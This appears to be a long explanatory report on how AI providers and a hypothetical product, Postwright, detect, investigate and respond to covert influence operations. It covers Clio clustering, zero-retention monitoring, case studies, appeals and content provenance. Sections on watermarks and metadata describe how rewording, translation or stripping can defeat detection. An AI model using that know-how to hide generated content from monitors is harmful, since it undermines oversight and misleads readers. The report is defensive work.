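An operation with 29 accounts can make each one look unremarkable, so a provider has to compare customers to find the group. Anthropic's main published tool for this is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". For each conversation, a model writes short descriptions of attributes such as the task and the language. Software converts one of these descriptions, usually the topic or task, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The standard k-means method then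 sorts the embeddings into clusters around central points. A larger model reads samples from each cluster and gives it a title and summary, and the system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test shows that Clio can sort conversations by topic, which is easier than finding abuse.

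Tamkin and colleagues found a large cluster of real conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play requests from many accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure. Clio also helped expose people reselling access to Claude. Several of these schemes used formats that a search for matching strings of text would have missed, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

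Only the role-play cluster involved content that was itself forbidden. The keyword requests are much closer to repurposing, because each output was acceptable and the problem was the coordination. But they were commercial spam, so they don't show how often Clio would catch political astroturfing. Before the 2024 US elections, the company ran Clio on conversations about politics and voting. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, which its rules banned at the time, rather than covert influence.

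Clio would probably suit the Bangladeshi operation, which sent requests in a rigid format through 29 accounts. It suits the Kenyan operation less well, because it might spread one account's tweets about electricity prices among clusters of ordinary marketing and politics. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't establish intent and isn't useful for finding a single extreme case.

A cluster can also consist of real people. A tenants' union might ask 300 members to write to their councillor, and many of them might use Postwright with the same suggested points. They would look coordinated because they are, but each member would be speaking for herself. Staff should look for signs that one person controls the accounts, such as shared payment details or a common administrator, before they treat similar requests as astroturfing. Anthropic took no automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone.

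Cost is unlikely to stop Postwright from doing this. A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 in 2024. At that rate, analysing Postwright's 1.2 million monthly posts would cost about $590, even if each post counted as a separate conversation. The reviewers' time would cost much more.

In its account of the 2025 persona business, Anthropic says its investigators used Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers together. It describes the investigators as a safety net for harm that its standard detection misses. The tools reduce millions of conversations to a manageable number of leads and people decide what the leads mean, which is a sensible division of work.

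### What monitoring does to privacy

Clio has two modes with very different privacy protections. For research on ordinary use, it prompts models to leave out private details, discards clusters with too few accounts, and uses another model to remove summaries that still identify someone. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and that final audit, and lets authorised staff trace results back to accounts, because they need to identify an account to remove it. Postwright shouldn't describe its abuse monitoring as anonymous just because it uses the same clustering method.

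Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it presented a pilot that lets outside researchers study how Claude is used. Even the more private mode has limits. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could recover medical details from summaries produced by a local copy of Clio. Summaries of customers' work therefore need the same protection as the work itself.

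If Postwright's monitoring records label one customer "opposition" and another "pro-government", they become a list of political opinions, whatever the company made them for. That list would be valuable to a hostile state, and reviewers could start to treat some opinions as suspicious. Postwright should record that the same text went to 12 accounts, but not which party it favoured. Staff can read the text if they open a review.

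Postwright should also limit how much text it keeps. It could reasonably delete briefs and posts after 30 days unless they are part of a review, but keep counts, connected accounts and the customer's statements about who will publish for a year. A refugee charity's briefs may describe its clients, and it would be hard to justify storing those for a year to catch eight operations. The other records should be kept longer because an operator may spend a year building a persona, and 30 days of text alone would show only the latest month.

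### Customers who keep no logs

Some businesses pay for model access on the condition that the provider keeps no prompts or answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have good reasons to ask for this. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. Approved API customers can have their content excluded from the logs, but must then make sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

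Without stored content, a provider can still run a live classifier, but it loses most of the evidence about accounts and groups. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately. Anthropic had the same problem with its most capable models, and on 9 June 2026 it introduced a 30-day retention requirement for them. The requirement covered organisations that had previously used the company's models without logs, including those that reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's other models kept their existing terms.

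Businesses objected, and both companies have looked for ways to monitor patterns without holding the content themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted their positions in August, but the companies have since moved closer. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing lets automated systems compare related interactions while the content stays in the customer's storage or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which analyses a rolling window of traffic in the customer's cloud account and sends warnings directly to the customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention.

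For business customers, these systems are the most important recent successors to Clio and hierarchical summarisation. They should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's access key, because the bank wants to know. They are less convincing when the customer is running the operation, because a warning about the French agency's articles, for example, would have gone to the agency itself. The examples in the two announcements include cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, but not influence operations.

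OpenAI can use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to act, but its staff can't read the flagged content to check whether the alert was a mistake unless the customer shares it. That would be a serious problem at a precision of 1.8%, when about 98 in every 100 alerts are mistakes. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns that detection may be less accurate when customers opt out of human review. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals among the remaining challenges.

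Postwright could offer a no-logs plan to established organisations that publish only under their own names. It shouldn't include the agent or scheduling to many accounts in that plan, because those features most need watching and, without logs, it would have little evidence of how they were used.

### A product built on another company's model

Postwright and its model developer each hold part of the record. Postwright has the customer's payment details, stored voices and connected accounts. The developer can compare Postwright's traffic with the prompts it receives from other products, but all of Postwright's requests may arrive under one business account. If they do, the developer needs more information to tell whether 50 posts about electricity prices came from one customer or 50.

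Safety identifiers partly solve this. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that products attach a stable code for each end user to every request. The product makes the code by hashing the username or email address, which turns it into a fixed string of characters that doesn't show the original. OpenAI can then report a problem with one user instead of with the whole product, but the codes are optional. Some products reach models through a gateway, a service that passes requests to several developers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how its gateway can forward the codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

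Each identifier refers to an account rather than a person, so the Bangladeshi operator would have had 29 of them. Postwright can more easily notice than the developer that these accounts share a card or a set of stored voices. If it does, it can tell the developer that the identifiers belong together.

Even combined, their records may leave out much of an operation. Claude couldn't generate images for the Bangladeshi operator, who probably took the image prompts to another company's model. The Data Center Bandwagon operators also used ChatGPT for clerical work such as extracting usernames and preparing data for spreadsheets. If they had written their comments in Postwright and done the clerical work elsewhere, Postwright's records would have included the plausible comments about electricity bills but not the lists of accounts.

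Postwright has a strong reason to send the identifiers anyway. OpenAI can block an identifier after a high-confidence violation, and a product can lose all access after repeated violations. Blocking an identifier only works if Postwright stops the user from opening another account. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a customer blocked by mistake has no simple way to regain access. Postwright should keep enough records to show what that customer was doing, and have a way to serve them through another supplier while it resolves the mistake.

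## Investigate suspected operations and act on them

If Postwright ran the classifier and the account-level signal together on its 40,000 accounts, about six accounts a year would trigger both. On the earlier assumptions, roughly four would belong to influence operations and two to honest customers. With so few, a person could investigate each one properly before closing any account.

An investigator has to find out where the text went, whether the apparent speakers are real, who is behind them and how many people they reached. Answering one of these questions well may not answer the others, as OpenAI's case against the International Burke Institute shows.

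### From promotional posts to a copied library

OpenAI began with some AI-generated social media posts and the cluster of ChatGPT accounts that had produced them. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and mostly asked for comments in English. The accounts' history showed that one user also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of what the channels had published. A designer might make such logos and a media-monitoring firm might order such summaries, but someone who does both is probably helping to run the channels.

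The investigators then searched public posts for the generated text and found it on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some of the accounts carried the institute's name, while others appeared to belong to ordinary people but did little except post its articles. Such a match links a ChatGPT account to a social media account, but it doesn't show who posted the text. In the Rybar case, OpenAI found exact matches and still couldn't confirm how the text had reached the accounts, some of which also posted material from elsewhere. Two strangers can easily write the same six-word comment, so Postwright should give much more weight to a long match, or to several matches from one batch.

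The posts led to the institute's website, registered in February 2025 with an address in Israel. OpenAI's models hadn't written the articles there. Investigators sampled 36 articles published between September 2025 and May 2026 that the site linked to its listed experts, and found that 34 were copies. One was a Migration Policy Institute article by three authors, which the site credited to a "Kate Howell". The photograph beside the name showed an Australian professor of food chemistry.

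OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the 36 articles. If the choice was random, the true share of copies among such articles is very likely above 80%. The sample leaves out the institute's own country reports, which were mostly attacks on Western governments. The copying is strong evidence that the institute misrepresented its research, but it isn't evidence of Russian involvement, because any essay mill could do the same. A better clue to the writers' language was an article on Germany that mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The phrase suggests machine translation from one of them, but it doesn't identify a particular country.

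OpenAI concluded that the ChatGPT accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but it didn't say who employed the users or who was paying. It also found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it couldn't determine how they were connected to the ChatGPT users.

Postwright should likewise state its confidence separately for the person typing, the organisation they work for and the client, since these often differ. Anthropic traced the 70 fake newsrooms to a French agency but couldn't identify the agency's customers. A single label such as "Russian operation" or "agency campaign" would hide the fact that the customers are unidentified.

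OpenAI found that typical posts got few views and that the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, though the related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. On this basis, OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the lower end of Category Three.

### What other investigators could see

OpenAI passed its findings to Meta, which could examine the same operators' activity on its own platforms. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes invented analysts and journalists on Instagram, with AI-made profile photos and videos in which they talked to the camera. The operators had also placed papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. OpenAI had reported neither finding. Meta removed the network and counted only about 200 followers for the network's Facebook Pages and another 200 on Instagram, after about $6,400 of advertising.

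| | Can see | Usually can't see | Contribution to the Burke case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, drafts, refused requests | Who read the posts, or what other tools wrote | Russian prompts and the text that matched public posts |
| Social network | Links between accounts, who pays for adverts, reach on its own service | How the operators produced the text | 24 accounts and Pages, with adverts paid for partly in Guatemalan quetzales |
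| Outside researchers | Public posts on every service, company registers, leaked files, people willing to talk | Private account data | Denials from supposed experts and partners, and the plans of a Russian contractor |

Postwright would fall between the first two rows, and could detect if one customer was posting both as the institute and as admirers who seem unconnected to it.

Outside researchers asked people on the institute's list about it, which neither company had reported doing. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found at least three current or former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, on the list, and none had heard of the institute. According to Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, the Czech vice-rector Radim Polčák told reporters he had "no idea what this is about". When The Insider, a Russian investigative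 outlet, contacted the UN, UNICEF, UNESCO, the World Bank and a Stockholm peace research institute, all denied being partners.

Journalists also had leaked files from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company associated with the long-running Doppelganger campaign. Lyndell and Aronov (2026), in *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, used them to describe the agency's work in Israel, including "expert centres" that had no expertise. ipress.ua's summary of a related investigation, *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*, gives a planned budget of about $80,000 for the project's first six months, plus around three million roubles a month for content, opinion leaders and accommodation. One journalist admitted taking cash to promote the institute's material, then later tried to withdraw the admission.

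The leak makes it fairly likely that the agency was behind the institute. But a plan and a budget don't show who instructed the ChatGPT users, and Meta covered the agency's campaigns in a separate part of its report, where it didn't include the Burke network. The evidence that the operators were in Russia is therefore stronger than the evidence that this company employed them.

The institute denies all of it. The Jerusalem Post quotes the institute as saying that it publishes original research and keeps a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". Keeping a library might explain the copied articles, but it can't explain why a paper on migration was credited to a food chemist.

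Later reporting also suggests that OpenAI's impact rating may be too low, though it was reasonable given what OpenAI had seen. Šlerka found that the institute's "sovereignty index" and several of its studies had appeared in reputable media outlets and academic texts. Media pickup would point to Category Four.

Some of the coverage overstated ChatGPT's role. According to the subtitle of Brandt's article, the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and index. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) also attributes the institute's published material to ChatGPT. OpenAI found only promotional posts, posts for some other channels, and logos. It could rule out its own models as the source of the website's articles, but it could not rule out other companies' models.

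### Leads from outside

Social media companies also pass information to AI companies. OpenAI began its "No Bell" investigation into articles about African politics after receiving a lead from Meta. Facebook's transparency settings showed that some of the operation's Pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. A Page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably acquired it from someone else.

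ChatGPT's records also contained instructions in Russian that the user attributed to a manager, with detailed feedback on drafts. The user said that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Investigators traced the articles to African news sites and checked their supposed author, Dr Manuel Godsin. Norway's national research repository and the library of the university that had allegedly awarded his doctorate had no record of him. His photograph also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's old networking profile. Someone had therefore reused the picture, but the student may have had no part in it.

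Without Meta's lead, OpenAI might have assumed the account belonged to a prolific freelance columnist, and Meta would have had only a few Facebook Pages that hardly anyone read if it had not had OpenAI's records. The operation was rated Category Four because of its articles on real news sites, which were outside both companies' services.

Two of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's September report began with outside tips. OpenAI supplied the tip in the Kenyan case after noticing an operator who had returned to its platform. The tip in the Central African case came from All Eyes on Wagner, which also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved, something a model provider can rarely do alone. Anthropic credits its own detection or investigations for the other seven cases.

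A tip can also lead investigators to many more accounts than it named. In a fraud case, Meta began with a set of advertising accounts supplied by an industry exchange and eventually disabled more than 10,000 accounts and other assets.

But informants can lie. The Chinese "cyber special operations" that OpenAI documented included filing abusive reports to get dissidents' social media accounts taken down. Postwright should publish an address for tips, thank the people who send them, and close no account until its own records support the accusation.

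### Choose a response

A company has options besides closing an account or leaving it open. The table lists those available to Postwright, from mildest to most serious.

| Response | When it fits | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question or warning | One contradiction, such as the food bank's appeal on 12 personal accounts | An honest customer can explain | It alerts an operator |
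| Feature limit | Good signs of concealment, but no proof | It stops automatic posting to many accounts and leaves ordinary writing alone | The customer can post by hand |
| Account closure | Invented speakers, supported by more than one kind of evidence | It ends access and the operator loses stored voices and settings | Postwright no longer sees what the operator does |
| Closing the whole organisation | Managers directed the work, or several staff took part | A colleague can't simply carry on | It can hurt uninvolved staff and clients |
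| Notifying partners | Account names or web addresses that others can check | A social network can remove the accounts that readers see | A mistake spreads to other companies |
| Publication | A finished case with well-supported attribution | Targets and researchers learn about it | It can harm innocent people and instruct operators |

If the customer is only drafting, it makes sense to wait a day or two before acting, because an investigator learns more from an account that is still active. If the trial agent is holding conversations as an invented person, Postwright should switch it off at once and investigate afterwards.

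Anthropic removed "the organization" as well as the account in its Central African, French and Kenyan cases. In the Kenyan case it also said it hadn't identified the organisation responsible, so the word may sometimes mean a shared customer account rather than a company. Closing everything was clearly justified for the French agency, because the agency itself had created the newsrooms. But if one of an honest agency's 30 clients turns out to be a front group, Postwright should close only that client's workspace and ask the agency what it knew, because closing the agency's whole account would take 29 other businesses offline.

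When notifying partners, Postwright should send identifiers and the reason for suspicion, but not the customer's other briefs. Meta publishes technical indicators from its cases in an open repository, and Anthropic lists web domains and account names so that others can search for them. Recipients can then check their own records instead of relying on someone else's conclusion.

Public reporting did the most to expose the Burke Institute. The account bans in August left its website running, and the site was still adding content when Brandt wrote about it in early September. OpenAI's report gave journalists in several countries a name to investigate. Within hours of The Insider publishing its investigation on 22 October, someone replaced the site with a parody that used the language of a policy institute to sell boxer shorts.

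### How long removal lasts

OpenAI exposed the "Stop News" operation in October 2024. A year later, it reported banning accounts that were producing similar content for websites posing as African and British news outlets, under the same names as before. By January 2025, a TikTok channel linked to the operation was also showing an AI newsreader. OpenAI's models apparently didn't make the newsreader, so banning ChatGPT accounts could not have stopped it.

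The operators did change their methods, switching from images to short videos. They generated an unusually large number of images before October 2024 and few afterwards. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, observed that the number of AI images had fallen drastically since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. For the videos, the operators had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces, write a video prompt for each piece and translate the script into French. The prompts were apparently for other companies' models.

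The extra effort brought few readers. By August 2025, the main X account had 172 followers and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets. The YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them.

The operation's removal from ChatGPT lasted less than a year, and its work may barely have paused. Its audience was small afterwards but had been small before, so there is no way to tell whether the removal kept it small.

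Doppelganger has lasted even longer. Meta first reported it in 2022 and was still removing it in 2026. The campaign went quiet in late January, returned in March with material for the Hungarian election, and went back to its usual French and German targets in May. Meta says its systems block most of the campaign's adverts before anyone sees them and that constant pressure makes the operators' work worse. Low-quality adverts with almost no text are consistent with that claim, although Meta is judging its own defences.

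Postwright should therefore keep watching for the operator to return after it closes an account. It can keep a record of the operation's connected accounts, payment details and standing instructions, and check new customers against it. Anthropic did something similar after banning the Bangladeshi operator, whom it expected to try again.

### Appeals and wrongful closure

Two of Postwright's six cases a year involve honest customers, and even a careful investigator could misjudge one of them. In the Burke case, for example, the institute's site listed real academics whose names it had taken. An investigator who closed the accounts of everyone on that list would have punished those academics.

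Postwright should tell a suspended customer which posts or accounts caused the decision, as well as naming the clause at issue, as its policy promises. It doesn't have to reveal its detection thresholds. The customer can then respond with evidence that would settle the matter, such as a named person who takes responsibility for the group, a client's confirmation, or 12 volunteers who say they agreed to post. The Burke Institute's public denial was unsigned and offered no such evidence. Brandt noticed that it also didn't address UNICEF's statement that it had never partnered with the institute.

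The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small online platforms to give users at least six months to contest a suspension free of charge, and forbids them to decide the complaint by automated means alone. A private writing tool may fall outside these rules, but they are a sensible minimum. Postwright should also let a suspended customer download its drafts and contact lists, unless those are part of the deception, so that a charity, for example, doesn't lose its Christmas appeal while it waits for a decision.

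If an appeal succeeds, Postwright has to restore the account and tell every company it notified. Otherwise, the customer may be locked out of Facebook because of a mistake Postwright has already corrected. For the same reason, Postwright shouldn't name a customer publicly until the time for an appeal has passed, unless someone is in immediate danger.

### What threat reports can't show

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has found and says they aren't typical. Published cases are therefore a good guide to what operators can do, but they don't reliably show how most operators work.

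The more serious gap is undetected operations. Suppose the nine cases in Anthropic's report were all it caught. Its detection rate would be 90% if it had missed one operation and 9% if it had missed 91, but the report would look the same. A rise from nine cases to 15 would also be hard to interpret, since it could result from more misuse, better detection or looser criteria for publication.

The same gap affects conclusions about methods. Meta found generative AI in every covert network it described, but still judged that behaviour-based detection works, because behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts had exposed those networks. An operation that hid these signs well wouldn't be in the report. Meta's totals since it began reporting, which include 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China, also count only the networks it disrupted, so they don't show which countries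 are most active.

Outsiders can check some findings more easily than others. Anyone can compare an article on the Burke site with the original, but only OpenAI can read the prompts. OpenAI has also revised a rating. It first put Stop News in Category Three because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites without the administrators' knowledge, so OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this correction, which was possible only because the case was public.

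Brandt wants AI companies to report on a regular schedule, as social media companies learned to do. This would make it harder for a company to hold back an awkward case until it was forgotten. But schedules can slip. Meta's list shows quarterly reports until May 2025 and roughly half-yearly ones since.

### Measures that would help

Postwright could estimate what share of operations it misses by planting test accounts. A few staff or contractors would imitate known operations, posting only to closed test pages, without telling the monitoring team. If the team found 12 of 20, its estimated detection rate would be 60%, although with so few accounts the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The test would also cover only the kinds of operations someone had already thought of. NATO's strategic communications centre ran a similar test from outside when it bought fake engagement. Anthropic's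 simulated campaigns test what a model will do rather than whether the company's investigators would notice.

Outside tips offer a cheaper way to estimate how many operations a provider misses. Suppose that over several years Postwright finds 12 operations itself and receives tips about six real operations, three of which it had already found. Since it had found half of the operations in the tips, it may be finding about half of all operations, which would put the total near 24. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The true total is higher if conspicuous operations are easier for everyone to find, as they probably are. Model providers could publish how many tips matched operations they had already found without revealing anything about their methods.

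Time to detection is the number of days between an operation's first use of the product and the company's response. Outsiders can sometimes work out an upper or lower limit from the dates in a report. The domain for the fake outlet Malaysia Pulse was registered on 10 May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers removals up to August, so the company acted within about 16 weeks of registration. The French agency's sites were publishing in step on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic removed the account in December at the earliest. If Claude was already writing for the sites in September, the response took at least 11 weeks. Anthropic reasonably calls this an early disruption because the sites hadn't built an audience, but they had published thousands of articles. Companies should report the delay along with the operation's output and reach at the time of removal.

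An outside auditor could examine the cases a company doesn't publish. Journalists and agencies such as VIGINUM can correct a published case, but they have no way to discover that a company cleared a real operation or closed an honest customer's account. For Postwright, an auditor bound by confidentiality would read every closure and appeal from the past year, plus a random sample of flagged accounts that staff had cleared. The Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, but those audits check whether companies meet their legal duties, so they don't necessarily produce a detection rate.

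## Label and detect content after it leaves the product

Social networks, journalists and readers normally see a post without the generator's records, but they may still be able to find out whether AI helped to make it. Content can carry provenance data, a record of how it was made, mainly in the form of signed metadata or a watermark. Where neither is present, software can guess from the style. All three methods give evidence about the tool, but identifying an influence operation requires evidence about the people behind the post.

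### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signed records called Content Credentials. When a generator makes a picture, it writes a short record of the tool and the time. It also computes a hash, a code that changes if the picture does, and signs the record and hash with a private key. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a public certificate. If someone has altered the picture without updating the record, the hashes won't match.

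An intact credential is strong evidence of where a file came from. A sample result in OpenAI's developer documentation shows the issuer, the image model and the time of creation to the second. But credentials are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can all remove or break them. Postwright's software could do this by accident when it resizes an avatar video for each network, so its engineers should check credentials in the output files as well as the input files.

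A missing credential therefore doesn't show whether content is AI-generated. Content with a credential isn't always AI-generated either, because camera makers and news organisations use the same standard for real photographs.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

A watermark changes the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes small adjustments to an image or a recording that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. The watermark often survives a screenshot, which removes metadata, but heavy cropping or compression can destroy it. It also carries much less detail than a signed record.

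OpenAI has attached Content Credentials metadata to its images since 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks and opened a public tool that checks an uploaded image for both. It extended the watermark and the tool to audio in July, and the tool now accepts PDFs too. A check can find one signal without the other, as in the sample result, which shows valid metadata but no watermark. Finding neither doesn't prove that an image was made without AI. The tool also can't recognise images from most other companies' models.

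### How a text watermark works

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Normally a random number determines which word is used. A watermark uses such choices to leave a pattern that only someone with the right key can detect.

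*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes the text watermark that is easiest to understand. Before the model generates each token, software uses a key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If the lists are equal in size, about half the tokens in ordinary writing will be green by chance, and watermarked text will have more.

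InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) explains the recent rollout in terms of these lists, but Claude and ChatGPT use gentler methods. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which replaces the usual source of randomness with the key and the last few words. OpenAI's textGrain creates several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the original ones, and the key selects which set to use. Both detectors check whether the words fit the key better than chance would explain.

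None of these methods works where the model has no real choice of next word. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica".

### Why a 30-word post is hard to test

Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance and a watermark raises the share to 65%. At three-quarters of a word per token, a 30-word post has 40 tokens and a 600-word article has 800. The detector compares the number of extra green tokens with the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. For a text of *T* tokens, the standard deviation is half the square root of *T*.

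| | 30-word post | 600-word article |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 | 800 |
| Green tokens expected by chance | 20 | 400 |
| Green tokens with the watermark | 26 | 520 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 14.1 |
| Extra green tokens, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| Chance that unmarked text scores as high | About 4% | Less than one in a trillion |

The number of extra green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. To keep false positives to 1%, the detector would have to require at least 28 green tokens in the short post. Only about three in ten watermarked posts of that length would have that many.

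A social network could get around this by testing an account's posts together. Thirty posts of 40 tokens each add up to 1,200 tokens, enough for a very clear result if the same model wrote them all. The network would need access to the detector, and it would have to choose the posts before testing them, since picking the high scorers afterwards would produce false positives. Even then, an honest bakery that uses Postwright every day could also test positive.

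### Measured accuracy after editing and translation

OpenAI's published figures show that its watermark detector works better on longer passages. With false positives set at 1%, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

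Accuracy also varies by language. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English, translated them into the EU's other 23 official languages and tested detection on the answers. At the same 1% setting, detection ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark for languages below 60%. Until that works well in every language, text from Postwright's Romanian customers would be harder to detect than text from its Spanish ones.

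Translation can add a watermark as well as remove one. If a volunteer writes the food bank's appeal and Claude translates it, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude generated every word of it. If an operator generates a comment with Claude and translates it with a tool that doesn't add a watermark, most or all of Claude's watermark disappears. A detector would probably flag only the volunteer's appeal, even though a person wrote the original.

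Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release might be marked even if Claude had only tidied it up. That seems unlikely for light proofreading. Anthropic explained two days later that a handful of corrections may be too few to register. But the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it thoroughly revised.

### Detectors that guess from style

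Commercial detectors such as Pangram use classifiers trained to recognise patterns common in machine-written text, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". They can therefore examine text from any model without the AI companies' watermark keys, including unwatermarked text from locally run models, but their results depend on how the people they assess write.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors. On average, they wrongly flagged 61% of 91 English-language exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar constructions.

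Newer detectors are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram was the only detector tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% and still detect AI text well. But the rate could be higher for second-language writers, and even 0.5% would mean 5,000 wrong flags for every million human-written posts. A social network shouldn't remove a post just because a detector flagged it.

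Watermarks flag the work of second-language writers who rely on AI to write in English, though they don't cause a person's own simple English to be mistaken for a machine's. BTW Media's *OpenAI's text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* reported that in 2024 OpenAI cited the possible effect on non-English speakers as one reason for its caution about text watermarks. A refugee charity that bought Postwright for its translation feature could face suspicion for using it.

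### Who can check

Each method depends on several parties doing their part:

| Method | Producer | Social network | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Creates and signs the record | Preserves it and displays it | Needs a tool that reads the standard |
| Image or audio watermark | Adds it during generation | Avoids heavy compression, and runs a detector if it wants to add a label | Needs a detector for that watermark |
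| Text watermark | Adds it as the model writes, and protects the key | Leaves the wording alone, and needs a detector to add a label | Needs access to that producer's detector |
| Style detector | Does nothing | Sets a threshold and handles appeals | Needs a reasonably long passage |

Ordinary readers don't yet have effective tools for detecting AI-generated text. OpenAI lets approved research and academic institutions apply to use its text detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview open to a wider range of organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers, news media and some businesses. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own output*, Byrne (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early version of text watermarking in 2022, as "gratified" by the EU's watermarking law but "disappointed" that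 the public had no effective detection tools.

The companies have reason to be cautious, since anyone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until it passed. Opening every detector wouldn't solve the problem either. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, each with its own key, so that a reader would have to consult a hundred detectors. If each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, a human-written text would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. A shared checking service would need a much stricter threshold, which would make short posts even harder to detect.

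### What social networks do with the marks

In 2024, Meta began to label images "Made with AI" if it found industry-standard markers in them. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching, so Meta changed the wording to "AI info". It later moved the label into a menu if AI had only edited the content. TikTok also started reading Content Credentials from other companies' tools in 2024. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic footage.

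These policies have worked unevenly. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to find out. The test used one video and is more than a year old, but it shows that viewers may not be told a video is synthetic even when its producer attaches a valid record.

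OpenAI has invited social networks to use provenance markers as one signal when they decide which civic content to recommend. This could limit the spread of a fake photograph of a closed polling station. But if a network demoted everything with a marker, it would also reduce the reach of a council candidate who had used ChatGPT to illustrate her leaflet. It would not affect someone who had stripped the metadata or used a model that doesn't add markers.

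OpenAI has a simpler safeguard for some election images. Since October 2026, when users request pictures that show election interference or might discourage voting, it has produced cartoon-like illustrations instead of realistic images. The style works as a label that survives a screenshot and needs no detector, although it can't help with text.

### "Made with AI" is not the same as "part of an influence operation"

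Since all of Postwright's customers use AI, an AI detector can't separate the honest ones from the rest. On a social network, where some people write without AI, it would help only slightly. If 90% of covert operators and 50% of honest marketers used AI, a positive result would multiply the odds that the author was a covert operator by 1.8.

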